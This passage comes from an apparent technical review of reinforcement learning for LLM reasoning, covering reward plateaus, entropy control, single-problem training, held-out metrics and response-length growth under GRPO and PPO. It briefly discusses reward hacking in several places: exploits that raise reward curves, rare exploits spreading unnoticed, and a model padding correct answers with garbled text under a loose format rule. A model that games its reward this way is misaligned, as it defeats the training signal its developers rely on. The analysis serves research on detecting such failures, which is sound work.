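Chen, Yang and colleagues say they saw a similar trend when they raised the cap to 24K and 32K, but their comparison at 24K suggests a much smaller effect. With the full set of prompts, AIME 2024 accuracy rose only from 62.2% to 63.3%, and the standard error of these scores is about 0.7 points. Training on only the hardest prompts raised accuracy to 65.9%, so most of the gain at that stage came from changing the prompts.

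A run that started at 24K gained very little and took much longer, while the run that went through 8K and 16K first did best. If the early cap had only held the policy back, starting at 24K should have worked at least as well. The cap evidently changed what the model learned, so the later jump was not simply progress that an uncapped run would have made sooner.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows the same kind of jump at a larger scale. Guo and colleagues doubled the model's response cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400, and they report that performance and response length both jumped substantially at that point. Some of the jump may have occurred because responses that the old cap would have cut off could now finish. Scoring the last checkpoint before the change under the new cap would separate this effect from learning.

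### When the policy stops sampling the better option

A policy can also stall because its rollouts have become too similar. The reward pressure is then close to zero, so no opposing force is needed to keep the policy in place. A better response may still have some probability, but it rarely appears in a batch. A response with a probability of 0.5% has only an 8% chance of appearing at least once in 16 rollouts, but a 92% chance in 512.

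In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had leveled off after 3,000 steps of training with 16 rollouts per prompt and continued training it with 512. Its math performance improved again. When they continued with 16 instead, performance stayed flat and then declined. They also doubled the maximum context length to 16,384 tokens for all further training, which implies that both continuations used the longer context. If so, context length can't explain the difference between them.

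Their analysis of a single update suggests another reason why small groups stall. When the rollouts earn a positive reward on balance, the update lowers the probability of all unsampled responses, including correct ones. The expected effect shrinks as the number of rollouts grows, because fewer likely responses are missing. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, some correct tokens lost probability with small groups, but none did with very large ones.

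Another approach is to keep the policy's responses from becoming too uniform. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that reinforcing a sufficiently likely response tends to lower entropy, while penalizing one tends to raise it. Entropy still falls overall under GRPO, even though its advantages average zero, because models are usually more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

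Their method, Entrocraft, discards rollouts with positive advantages when entropy is below a target range and rollouts with negative advantages when entropy is above it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on up to 400,000 math samples and compared Entrocraft with plain GRPO and two modified forms of clipping. Clip-Higher allows larger increases in probability, and Clip-Cov excludes some of the tokens that reduce entropy most. The table gives percent accuracy on AIME 2025.

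| Training samples | GRPO | Clip-Higher | Clip-Cov | Entrocraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| 200,000 | 10.1 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| 300,000 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 14.2 | 14.8 |
| 400,000 | 9.4 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 16.2 |

GRPO stayed flat while all three alternatives kept improving, so the model could have learned more from this data than it did with GRPO. AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or so are unreliable, but the gap between GRPO and Entrocraft grew from 3.2 to 6.8 points. The gap was smaller on MATH-500, an easier test (79.9% against 76.6% after 400,000 samples).

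The best schedule lowered the entropy target steadily from between 0.6 and 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2. A constant target of 0.5 made training unstable after about 200,000 samples. Li and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of failures late in training, when a method that discards successes has little left to learn from. Falling entropy may therefore be a problem in plain GRPO only because it happens too early.

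The comparison is less direct than the one in *BroRL* because Entrocraft controlled entropy from the start of training. The result shows that a run can avoid the plateau, but not that raising entropy would improve a policy already on it.

### Clipping and a falling learning rate

Clipping mostly slows a policy down, because changes in probability are measured from the updated policy with each new batch. A response could go from 1% to 60% in 23 batches even if its probability never rose by more than a factor of 1.2 per batch. A plateau lasting hundreds of batches therefore needs another explanation, unless clipping discards most of the useful signal every time. Guo and colleagues warn that a low clipping limit can cut off the gradients of many tokens and make the model worse. In the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, they set the limit high enough that a probability could grow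 elevenfold before clipping applied.

A falling learning rate can flatten any reward curve. Many schedules shrink the step size toward zero, and the policy then stops moving however strong the gradient is. If the learning rate drops by 1% at every step, all the remaining steps add up to only about 100 steps of the current size. Nothing counteracts the reward here, so the gradient still shows the pressure to increase it. Raising the learning rate lets the policy move again, but it also amplifies sampling noise, and the average reward may dip before it rises.

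### The constraint-release test

These cases suggest a general test for a plateau, which is to loosen one constraint and see whether the policy moves at once and in which direction. An engineer should continue training two copies of the same checkpoint, one with the constraint loosened and one without, because the unchanged copy shows whether the policy would have moved anyway. Both copies need the same prompts and the same number of rollouts, unless the number of rollouts is the constraint being tested.

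How quickly reward rises after a constraint is loosened helps identify the kind of plateau. If a KL penalty was balancing a strong reward gradient, reward should begin to rise within the first few updates. If the policy had stopped sampling a better option, reward may not rise until the policy samples that option again. If reward changes before any update, the change comes from the new setting itself, for example because longer responses can now finish.

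The direction matters because a policy can change even when the reward doesn't favor the change. A KL penalty also keeps equally rewarded responses near their original proportions. Once an engineer weakens it, noise can shift the policy among those responses while the reward stays the same. Higher reward in the copy with the weaker penalty is the first sign that the penalty was holding back optimization pressure. The engineer then has to check the rollouts to see how the policy earned the increase, because more careful reasoning and a newly common exploit can raise the reward curve in the same way.

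Loosening a constraint also changes the optimization problem, which limits what the test can establish. Lowering β leaves the reward for each response unchanged, so the resulting movement reveals pressure that already existed. Raising a length cap, however, changes the score of some responses from 0 to 1. There was no incentive to produce them under the old cap, so the movement shows pressure only under the new cap. Both results are useful to anyone who expects the setting to change later, as it did partway through the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

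If the policy does not move after an engineer loosens a constraint, that constraint may have had no effect, or a second one may have taken over. For example, a policy with very low entropy might not change when the engineer removes the KL penalty, but might improve once the number of rollouts also increases. A negative result therefore applies only to the constraints loosened, and only for the amount and duration tested.

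## Held-out performance after training accuracy saturates

An engineer can also keep training with the same setup after almost every attempt succeeds, and test the policy on tasks that the reward doesn't cover. A score on such tasks is a held-out metric. The training curve has almost no room to rise by then, but researchers have recorded held-out scores rising, staying flat and falling.

### Training on a single problem

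In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model with extensive pretraining on mathematics, on one algebra problem about finding the wind's speed from its pressure on a sail. To fill a batch, they copied the problem 128 times and sampled eight responses to each copy, so every step used 1,024 attempts at the same problem. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for the listed answer, a weak KL penalty, a weak entropy bonus and weak weight decay.

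The listed answer is 12.8, but the exact value is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.699. Before training, the model usually got every step right except the cube root. It answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 samples and 12.8 in only 6.3%, so much of what it learned directly from the reward was to give an incorrectly rounded answer.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single math problem about a sail, and training accuracy saturated before step 100. The model's average score on six math benchmarks then rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When they trained on a single geometry problem instead, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. They call this post-saturation generalization. Over the full runs, the average rose from 17.6% to 35.0% with the sail problem and to 35.7% with the geometry problem, compared with 35.9% when training on 1,209 problems.

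The size of the late gains is uncertain. Steps 1,540 and 2,000 are the best of about 100 checkpoints in each run, selected on the same benchmarks used to measure the gains, so luck inflates both figures. The benchmark average is also sensitive to number format: storing the same untrained model in a different format changed it from 17.6% to 19.6%. A trained model may be less sensitive, but the 3.4-point gain is not far above that 2-point change. The 9.9-point gain is much harder to dismiss, though it is measured from step 500, long after saturation, and so depends on the score at that particular step.

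After about 1,300 steps, the model's responses to the sail problem became much longer and their entropy rose. By step 1,860, they mixed the correct calculation with long stretches of unreadable text in several languages. Their score stayed the same because the reward depends only on the final answer. At the same checkpoint, the model scored 74% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and its test answers were still readable. On one test problem it used the rational root theorem, which it had not tried at step 1,300. Wang and colleagues date the overfitting to about step 1,400 for the sail problem, after 1.4 million attempts, and to about step 1,800 for the geometry problem.

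They also counted test responses that contained "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate". The count rose mostly after step 1,250, more than a thousand steps after training accuracy saturated. In the run with 1,209 problems, these words became slightly less common as responses got shorter. Counting three words is a crude measure of self-checking, and longer responses have more chances to include them. The count shows that the model's behavior on test problems was still changing, but it doesn't show that more checking raised its scores.

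### What drove the late gains

Wang and colleagues repeated the sail-problem training with different loss terms switched on to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the best MATH-500 score from each run.

| Terms in the update | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 39.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4 |
| Reward | 71.8 |
| Reward and weight decay | 71.4 |
| Reward, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8 |
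| Reward, weight decay, KL penalty and entropy bonus | 74.8 |
| Reward and entropy bonus | 75.6 |

The untrained model scored 36.0%. The score in the first row is higher even though that model wasn't trained either, which again shows the effect of the number format and of picking the best checkpoint. The reward term alone produced most of the total improvement, but most of that improvement came early, so the table doesn't show what caused the late gains.

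The curves over time show that, without the entropy bonus, the benchmark average improved little after step 150, soon after training accuracy saturated. The bonus raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling rollouts at a higher temperature, which makes them more varied, added another 0.8. The late gains therefore depended on keeping the responses varied.

The entropy bonus alone could not have sustained those gains. Without any reward, it raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps, but further training made the outputs random and accuracy fell to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the entropy bonus pushes the model to try different ways of solving the problem, some of which fail, and the reward then makes the failing ones less likely. They recorded a nonzero policy gradient loss after step 100, as expected if training accuracy stays slightly below 100%.

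If this explanation is right, reward pressure continued throughout the plateau. It mostly corrected failures that the entropy bonus caused, and test scores improved as a side effect, since they earned no reward. The ablations don't test this directly because each one ran from the start of training. A direct test would continue training from the step 100 checkpoint with and without the reward term.

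The choice of rewarded answer also affected held-out performance. When Wang and colleagues changed the listed answer to 12.7, the model reached 73.4% on MATH-500. When they changed it to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes guesses, it reached only 57.0%, although training accuracy saturated in both runs. A wrong answer that the model could not guess gave 64.4%, about the same as the entropy bonus alone. Rewarding 4 was therefore worse than giving practically no reward.

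### Format correction and grokking

Part of the improvement comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The benchmarks' automatic grader requires the final answer to be inside a box, and the untrained model boxed an answer in only about 60% of its MATH-500 responses. Around 40% of its responses on that test also ended in repetition, which can prevent the model from reaching an answer. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the model with a reward for any final answer that the grader could read, right or wrong. This raised the MATH-500 score to 65.4% and the six-benchmark average to 29.2%. The gain in the average was two-thirds of the gain from training on the sail problem. They suspect that the entropy bonus alone also works mainly by correcting the format.

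They also trained on a problem that asked only for the cube root of 2,048. This gave an average of 30.0%, compared with 35.0% for the full sail problem. Learning to give the listed answer was evidently not enough to match the full problem's result, and they suggest that a problem with more steps leaves more room to explore after saturation.

Format correction explains the early gains better than the late ones. The next table shows results from the sail-problem run on MATH-500. For the last column, a larger model judged whether the response contained the correct answer, boxed or not.

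| Step | Boxed answers (%) | Accuracy, automatic grader (%) | Accuracy, judge model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | 36.0 | 35.8 |
| 20 | 83.6 | 53.8 | 57.2 |
| 60 | 97.4 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| 500 | 96.6 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| 1,300 | 96.6 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| 1,860 | 94.2 | 74.0 | 74.6 |

The model made almost 90% of its total gain by step 60. Putting answers in boxes does not fully explain this early gain, because the judge found no correct answer anywhere in most of the untrained model's responses. Boxing cannot explain any of the remaining 4.2 points, since the share of boxed answers fell slightly over that period. This later gain is only 21 problems out of 500 and could be partly luck, as step 1,860 is the run's best checkpoint on this test. But scores from both graders rose steadily across the later checkpoints, so a small real improvement is more likely than luck.

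The late gains also resemble grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data, does badly on test data for a long time, and then suddenly generalizes. Grokking depends strongly on regularization such as weight decay. Wang and colleagues argue that their result is different because training with the reward and the entropy bonus works just as well without weight decay or a KL penalty. Test scores also rose steeply while training accuracy was still rising, which supports their argument.

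The weight-decay comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. At the settings used, weight decay shrinks the weights by less than 0.02% over 2,000 steps, so removing it was unlikely to change anything. The comparison does rule out weight decay as the cause of the late gains, but it doesn't show what stronger weight decay would have done.

### Where the late gains don't appear

The run with 1,209 problems showed the opposite pattern. Training accuracy had not saturated after 2,000 steps, but Wang and colleagues saw no significant improvement on the tests after step 1,000, and test performance had begun to drop. The one-problem runs kept improving on the tests after their training accuracy saturated by step 100, so an engineer who watched only the training curve would have misjudged both kinds of run.

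Both long late rises come from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and other models did not reproduce them. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, training on one problem began to hurt performance after about 100 steps, while training on four or 16 problems kept helping for longer. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, performance began to decline before step 200 in almost every run.

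Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, looked for late gains more systematically. They trained several models with GRPO on only eight problems from mathematics, science or graph algorithms. They defined each run's saturation step as the first step at which its average training reward reached 99% of its maximum. They compared the held-out gain up to that step with the largest additional gain at any later checkpoint. The table shows the results on MATH-500, which they used to evaluate models from all three training domains.

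| Training problems | Model | Saturation step | Gain before (points) | Largest gain after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Math | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Math | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 25.3 | 0.8 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 32.3 | 2.1 |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
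| Graph | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 21.0 | 2.1 |
| Graph | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 9.1 | 3.8 |

In most rows, gains were much larger before saturation than after it. The last column overstates the later gains because it uses the best of many noisy checkpoints. By the stated definition, that column should never be negative, so the −1.9 suggests that the calculation left out the saturation step. On another test, a puzzle called Quantum Lock, the Llama model trained on graph problems gained 10.1 points before saturation and 7.1 after. Its reward saturated after 29 steps, so most of the run came after saturation.

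The 99% threshold also makes the late gains look smaller. If training accuracy ends at 100%, any held-out gains made while it climbs from 95% to 99% go in the "before" column, although that climb looks almost flat on an ordinary plot. In the one-weight model described earlier, the weight moves about as far during that climb as it does as accuracy rises from 50% to 84%.

These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. Rahman and colleagues report a training objective with a KL penalty but no entropy bonus, and the sail-problem run also stalled without that bonus once training accuracy saturated. The two studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

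### Fast saturation and memorization

Rahman and colleagues argue that how long training reward keeps rising predicts how well a model generalizes. The Llama models reached their maximum reward quickly and gained little on the tests, while the Qwen models took longer and gained more. They conclude that the fast models were memorizing answers. Strong support comes from an experiment in which they replaced the correct answers to some training problems with the model's own most common wrong answers. On math, Llama's training reward curve looked almost the same whatever share they replaced, up to 90%, but its test performance suffered once half or more of the answers were wrong.

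Saturation speed distinguishes the two model families better than it predicts which models within a family will gain more. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated well before Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on both math and science problems, but gained more on MATH-500. Part of the reason may be that it learned to format its answers correctly. It scored only 3.2% on MATH-500 before training in tests by Wang and colleagues, so it had much to gain from this.

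Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so lack of variety doesn't explain the fast models' failure. Rahman and colleagues instead point to reasoning faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps support the final answer. According to a judge model, Llama's correct math answers were much less likely to have such support. On science problems, however, the judge rated all the models highly. Only a combined measure, the variety among faithful responses, matched the models' ranking in all three domains.

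An experiment on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B gives better evidence about causes. Rahman and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on solutions to about 43,500 math problems, with either the full reasoning or only the final solution, and then used reinforcement learning on eight problems. Fine-tuning on the full reasoning made the reward climb for longer and improved test scores, while fine-tuning on final solutions did neither. Additional pretraining on mathematical text increased the benefit. How much a model learns before its reward saturates therefore depends heavily on its earlier training, and prolonging the climb by other means, such as a lower learning rate, might achieve nothing.

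They recommend tracking both training reward and held-out performance. If both are flat, they conclude that the model has gained all it can from reinforcement learning and that more training is unlikely to help. This is a much better stopping rule than a flat reward curve alone, and under it, the one-problem runs would have continued. But it applies only to the current setup. The stalled model in *BroRL*, for example, improved again with more rollouts per prompt.

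### When held-out metrics disagree

Whether a run appears to have stopped improving can also depend on the metric used to measure held-out performance. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, without human-written solutions. During early training they tracked pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts is correct. Pass@1024 rose and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.

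They interpret this as two phases, a "discovery" phase in which the model becomes able to solve new problems and a "sharpening" phase in which it solves them more reliably. Pass@1 can rise substantially while pass@1024 barely changes. For example, a model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 independent attempts. Raising its success rate to 50% therefore adds almost 50 points to pass@1 on that problem but less than one point to pass@1024.

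The same calculation suggests that discovery may continue after pass@1024 levels off. If the success rate on a very hard problem rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, pass@1024 rises only from 0.1% to 1%. The model has become ten times as likely to solve the problem, but neither metric changes much. A rare exploit could become more common in the same way without anyone noticing.

Held-out performance can improve in one subject while declining in another. Wang and colleagues also tested their models on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. Training on 1,209 math problems doubled the math average but lowered ARC-Easy accuracy from 48.0% to 42.2%. Training on the geometry problem alone instead raised ARC-Easy accuracy to 55.8%.

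### Comparing training and held-out progress

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, propose a way to check whether held-out performance keeps pace with training reward. They fit a smooth curve to each one to estimate its starting value R₀ and its plateau R∞. Then they convert each score R(t) into the fraction of the climb that is complete:

u(t) = (R(t) − R₀) / (R∞ − R₀)

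They plot held-out progress against training progress. A run in which both advance together follows the diagonal. They call this co-saturation. If held-out performance lags, the curve drops below the diagonal.

They also compare speeds. If a score closes a constant fraction of its remaining gap at every step, −log(R∞ − R(t)) is a straight line whose slope λ measures how fast the gap closes. They estimate λ over a moving window and take the ratio

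ρ(t) = λ(held-out) / |λ(training)|

A ratio near 1 means the two gaps are closing at the same pace. Ghosh and colleagues treat a fall toward 0 as a sign of reward hacking.

Ghosh and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school word problems, using groups of 4 or 16 rollouts and two random seeds. With groups of 4, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat fell well below the diagonal, and their ratios stayed below 1 throughout. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with groups of 16 had the best match, with a ratio close to 1 for the middle 80% of training. Larger groups generally brought held-out progress closer to training progress, which they attribute to less noisy gradients.

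The results for groups of four are uncertain because the fitted curves for held-out performance matched the data poorly for both models that appeared to lag, with R² between about 0.55 and 0.69. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the poor fit to too few evaluations, since they tested the models only every 100 steps. But the comparison with the diagonal uses the plateaus from these fits, so a fitting error can look like a lag.

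Their method also measures when held-out gains arrive, not how large they are. Suppose training reward rises from 0.30 to 0.90 while the held-out score rises from 0.30 to 0.32, and both curves have the same shape. The run lies exactly on the diagonal and its ratio is 1, although almost none of the training gain transferred.

Describing a low ratio as reward hacking is also misleading. An exploit of the answer checker that also works on new problems would raise held-out reward along with training reward, so the run would look healthy. Held-out reward that lags behind training reward is better evidence of ordinary overfitting.

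The ratio becomes meaningless as training reward approaches its plateau, because the slope in the denominator approaches zero. Ghosh and colleagues warn that this effect causes the late spikes in their plots. The ratio can show that held-out performance is falling behind while training reward is still rising, but after saturation an engineer has to look at the held-out curve itself and compare its changes with its noise.

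### A collapse after a held-out plateau

A policy may still be changing even when its held-out curve is flat. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write hints for hard math problems. A frozen 32-billion-parameter model then made 128 attempts at each problem using up to ten hints. They compared two rewards for the hint writer: the success rate with the best hint, and a binary reward of 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise.

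Both versions were tested on 1,000 problems that the larger model had failed in all 128 attempts without hints. The share of these problems solved within 128 attempts rose steeply for about 200 steps and then stayed around 38% to 40%. Another 128 attempts without hints solved about 19%, because some of the problems were hard but not impossible. The version with the pass-or-fail reward took about 100 steps longer to reach the same level.

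When Labiad and colleagues kept training, the version whose reward was the best hint's success rate dropped to about 28% near step 750 and then only partly recovered. The drop is far too large to be sampling noise, since repeated evaluations without hints varied by only about 1.4 points. Around the same time, the hint writer's entropy rose sharply, its KL divergence from the reference model grew, and the share of its outputs that hit the length limit rose to about 60%.

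The researchers attribute the collapse to unstable training. The cut-off outputs produced poor hints, which earned less reward, so the reward did not favor this change. The held-out score plateaued for hundreds of steps before the policy broke down. The pass-or-fail version stayed stable, but its run ended at step 750, just when the other version collapsed, so it might also have collapsed with more training.

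## Response length and reasoning style after accuracy levels off

A policy's response length can change while accuracy stays flat, as it did late in the run on the sail problem. Problems the policy already solves give the clearest evidence about what causes such changes, because longer responses to them can't earn more reward.

### Longer answers to solved problems

Tang and colleagues tracked the length of responses to simple questions that their model got right on the first attempt. The responses kept getting longer as training continued, a pattern they call length inertia. They describe it as a lazy shortcut, in which the model learns to write more as a safe way to collect reward. But their reward gives one point for a correct answer and one for the required format, so lengthening a response that is already correct doesn't increase its reward.

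The set of tracked questions may also have changed. As a model improves, it starts to answer harder questions correctly on the first attempt, and those tend to need longer responses. The average response length could then rise even if the model answered each question as briefly as before.

Tang and colleagues also compared response windows of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters. With the larger window, the average response was nearly twice as long, but the reward was only marginally higher. They conclude that the model uses whatever length is available instead of reserving longer responses for hard problems. The average length can't establish that, because much longer responses to the hard problems alone could double it.

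In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose a fixed set of problems on which every rollout was correct at the start of training, so that GRPO gave every response an advantage of zero. The average response to these problems still got longer during training, as did the average response to test problems that the model also solved from the start. Test problems never enter the update, so training on other problems must have caused that growth. Responses also got longer under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written solutions, so this kind of growth doesn't require a reward.

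Wu and colleagues also counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning. These words became more common during reinforcement learning, more so on hard problems than on easy ones that the model always solved. As with the word counts from the sail problem, the increase may simply reflect longer responses.

Training doesn't always lengthen responses. In one benchmark result, ordinary reinforcement learning shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's average response on MATH-500 from 4,026 to 3,658 tokens, while accuracy barely changed (92.2% before, 92.5% after). The model's responses were already long before this training because it had learned to imitate a stronger reasoning model.

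### How the loss weights tokens

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage A. In the original formula, it then divides the response's contribution to the update by its length L:

(A / L) · (sum over tokens of ∇ log π(token))

This is often called a sample-level loss. A token-level loss leaves out the division by L, or divides all responses in a group or batch by the same number.

The table compares wrong responses of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens in a group where half the responses are correct, so each wrong response has an advantage of −1.

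| | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each token, divided by length | −0.001 | −0.00025 |
| Sum of the weights, divided by length | −1 | −1 |
| Weight on each token, not divided | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of the weights, not divided | −1,000 | −4,000 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because the learning rate and the optimizer set the overall scale. With the division, each token of the long wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty on each token of the short one. For correct answers the signs reverse, and each token of the short answer gets four times as much reinforcement as each token of the long one.

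The undivided sum is the ordinary policy gradient, which on average pushes toward higher reward, so length matters only if it affects the reward. The divided version pushes, on average, toward a higher value of A / L. A short correct answer has the highest value (+0.001), followed by a long correct answer (+0.00025), a long wrong answer (−0.00025) and a short wrong answer (−0.001). The loss therefore favors long wrong answers over short ones, even though both receive the same reward.

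Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO to remove it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using no KL penalty. Under both methods, responses got longer as the reward rose. When the reward gains slowed, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited their growth. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on the benchmarks. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the length division alone.

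Liu and colleagues found the same bias in five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which perform the same division as GRPO even though PPO's formula doesn't include it.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* disputes their argument because a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. The two effects do cancel in the table, where the total is −1 for both answers. But the bias remains, because the log-probability of a whole response is the sum over its tokens, and dividing the loss by length gives that sum a quarter as much weight for the long answer as for the short one. The paper's own analysis also predicts that wrong answers push length up and correct ones push it down, so the disagreement is mostly about the derivation.

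The same paper offers a striking demonstration with PPO. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned a reward of −0.5. Its responses nevertheless got longer as the loss fell. PPO usually assigns most of the final reward to the last few tokens, with credit fading by a factor λ for each token further back. When the code averages the loss over a response of T tokens, the result is roughly

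loss ≈ −R / (T · (1 − λ))

where R is the final reward minus what a second network, the value network, predicted just before the end. With R = −0.5 and the usual λ = 0.95, the loss is 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.0025 for 4,000. The policy can lower its loss by failing at greater length, even though the reward never changes. This pressure should fade if the value network learns to predict −0.5, because R then approaches zero.

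*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the growth in response length to GRPO giving every token in a response the same advantage, combined with dividing by response length. The equal advantages shouldn't favor long responses by themselves. When the only reward comes at the end and isn't discounted, every token precedes the same reward, so equal credit makes the update noisier without biasing it. The paper's explanation therefore depends on the division by length.

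### Spillover from hard problems

Even a loss with no length bias can make responses to easy problems longer, because the policy uses the same weights for easy and hard problems. Wu and colleagues propose this explanation for their results. Suppose that attempts at a hard problem succeed more often when the model stops to check its work. The group of sampled responses contains both passes and failures, so the update makes checking more likely. The same update also makes the word "wait" more likely in responses to easy problems, and each "wait" tends to start another stretch of reasoning. Every response to the easy problems is still correct, so all advantages are zero and the reward does not reverse the change.

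The growth on test problems and the larger rise in reasoning words on hard problems both fit this account. But the training loss also divides by response length, which would favor long failed responses on the hard problems. The measurements can't show whether the habit spread because it helped or because the loss penalized it too lightly. Training on the easy problems alone would test a prediction that both explanations share, that growth should mostly disappear. Changing the loss formula in the full run would distinguish between them.

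### Loose format rules

A reward may also place no constraint on where a response ends. Tang and colleagues compared two format rules, the looser of which only required the model to mark off its reasoning from the rest of the response. Under this rule, response length increased rapidly while the reward stagnated. They read the responses and found that the model gave its answer and then produced garbled text without stopping.

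To receive credit under the stricter rule, a response also had to mark off its answer text and follow it immediately with the token that ends a response, and the runaway growth did not occur. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in early experiments with logic puzzles, in which the model added irrelevant nonsense to its answers until the researchers tightened the rules.

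Under the loose format, the reward did not penalize garbled text. Tang and colleagues say that the model exploited the format, but the stagnant reward suggests that the garbled text earned nothing. Every token after a correct answer shares that answer's positive advantage, so an update can reinforce text that merely happened to follow it. Under the strict rule, the reward depends partly on stopping, so training does push the model to stop.

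### Opposite results from the same change

Tang and colleagues compared the two ways of weighting tokens on their 104-billion-parameter model. The token-level loss made responses much longer, while the sample-level loss, which divides by length, kept their length flat. They therefore started with the token-level loss to encourage long reasoning, then switched to the sample-level loss to stop the growth. Liu and colleagues had recommended the reverse. In their experiment, dividing by length made responses too long, and removing the division helped.

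The two experiments cover different phases of training. Tang and colleagues made their comparison in the first stage, while a pretrained model was learning to reason and its reward was rising. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, responses grew under both losses while the reward was rising, and the gap appeared when the gains slowed. Longer reasoning may raise the reward early on, in which case the undivided loss correctly makes responses longer. Later, the bias of the divided loss would show up as responses that keep growing without further reward.

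The results may also depend on whether the longest responses tend to be right or wrong. Suppose a group has one response of 4,000 tokens and one of 1,000, and only one is correct. Without division by length, the long response contributes 80% of the update's weight, so the update mainly reinforces long reasoning if that response is correct and mainly suppresses it if the response is wrong. With the division, each response contributes half. A large model that is learning to reason may often succeed on its longest attempts, while a small one may produce its longest responses when it cannot solve the problem.

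*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) provides evidence for the second half of this explanation. With the divided loss, a 1.7-billion-parameter base model trained unstably, and its wrong answers were much longer than its correct ones. Its response lengths also varied widely for the same prompt, with a standard deviation that averaged 1.10 times the mean. A distilled model of similar size, which already wrote long responses, averaged only 0.45 times the mean and trained stably with the same loss. Whether the loss divides by response length matters more when lengths vary more within a group.

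An unsuccessful attempt to shorten responses supports the same conclusion. Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and trained on only the shortest eight, but responses eventually became longer than in the run that used all 16. They suspect that discarding long responses also discarded the long failures, so the update no longer penalized them.

The studies also differ in the number of updates per batch, which can affect response length. Tang and colleagues at first made 16 updates for each batch of rollouts, so later updates used responses from an outdated policy. Nohara and colleagues tried the same batch sizes on the 1.7-billion-parameter base model and saw both length and test scores fall. When they made one update per batch, length rose steadily. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) also reports that responses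 grew faster when every update used fresh rollouts. It is therefore risky to attribute a difference between two laboratories' results to token weighting alone.

Division doesn't always keep length flat, since Wu and colleagues used it and responses still grew. Testing the proposed reconciliation would require training a base model and a distilled model with each loss, keeping everything else equal, and measuring correct and wrong answers separately.

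### When length and accuracy separate

Xie and colleagues describe two runs in which response length and accuracy did not rise together, as they usually would if longer reasoning caused higher accuracy. In one run, reward and validation accuracy improved while responses got slightly shorter. In the other, responses kept getting longer but neither reward nor accuracy improved. Neither trend therefore guarantees the other. Both runs started from the same model and used the same algorithm, but they differed in hyperparameters and puzzle difficulty, so the comparison does not identify which setting caused the extra length.

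Particular reasoning words are also a poor guide to accuracy. Xie and colleagues found that responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored better than those without, while responses containing "recheck" scored worse. The word itself may not cause the lower scores, since a model may write "recheck" mostly when it is struggling with a problem.

Further training can also make responses much shorter. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* used PPO to train two distilled reasoning models on eight MATH problems that the models could solve at least sometimes. The table shows averages over three math benchmarks and a set of science questions.

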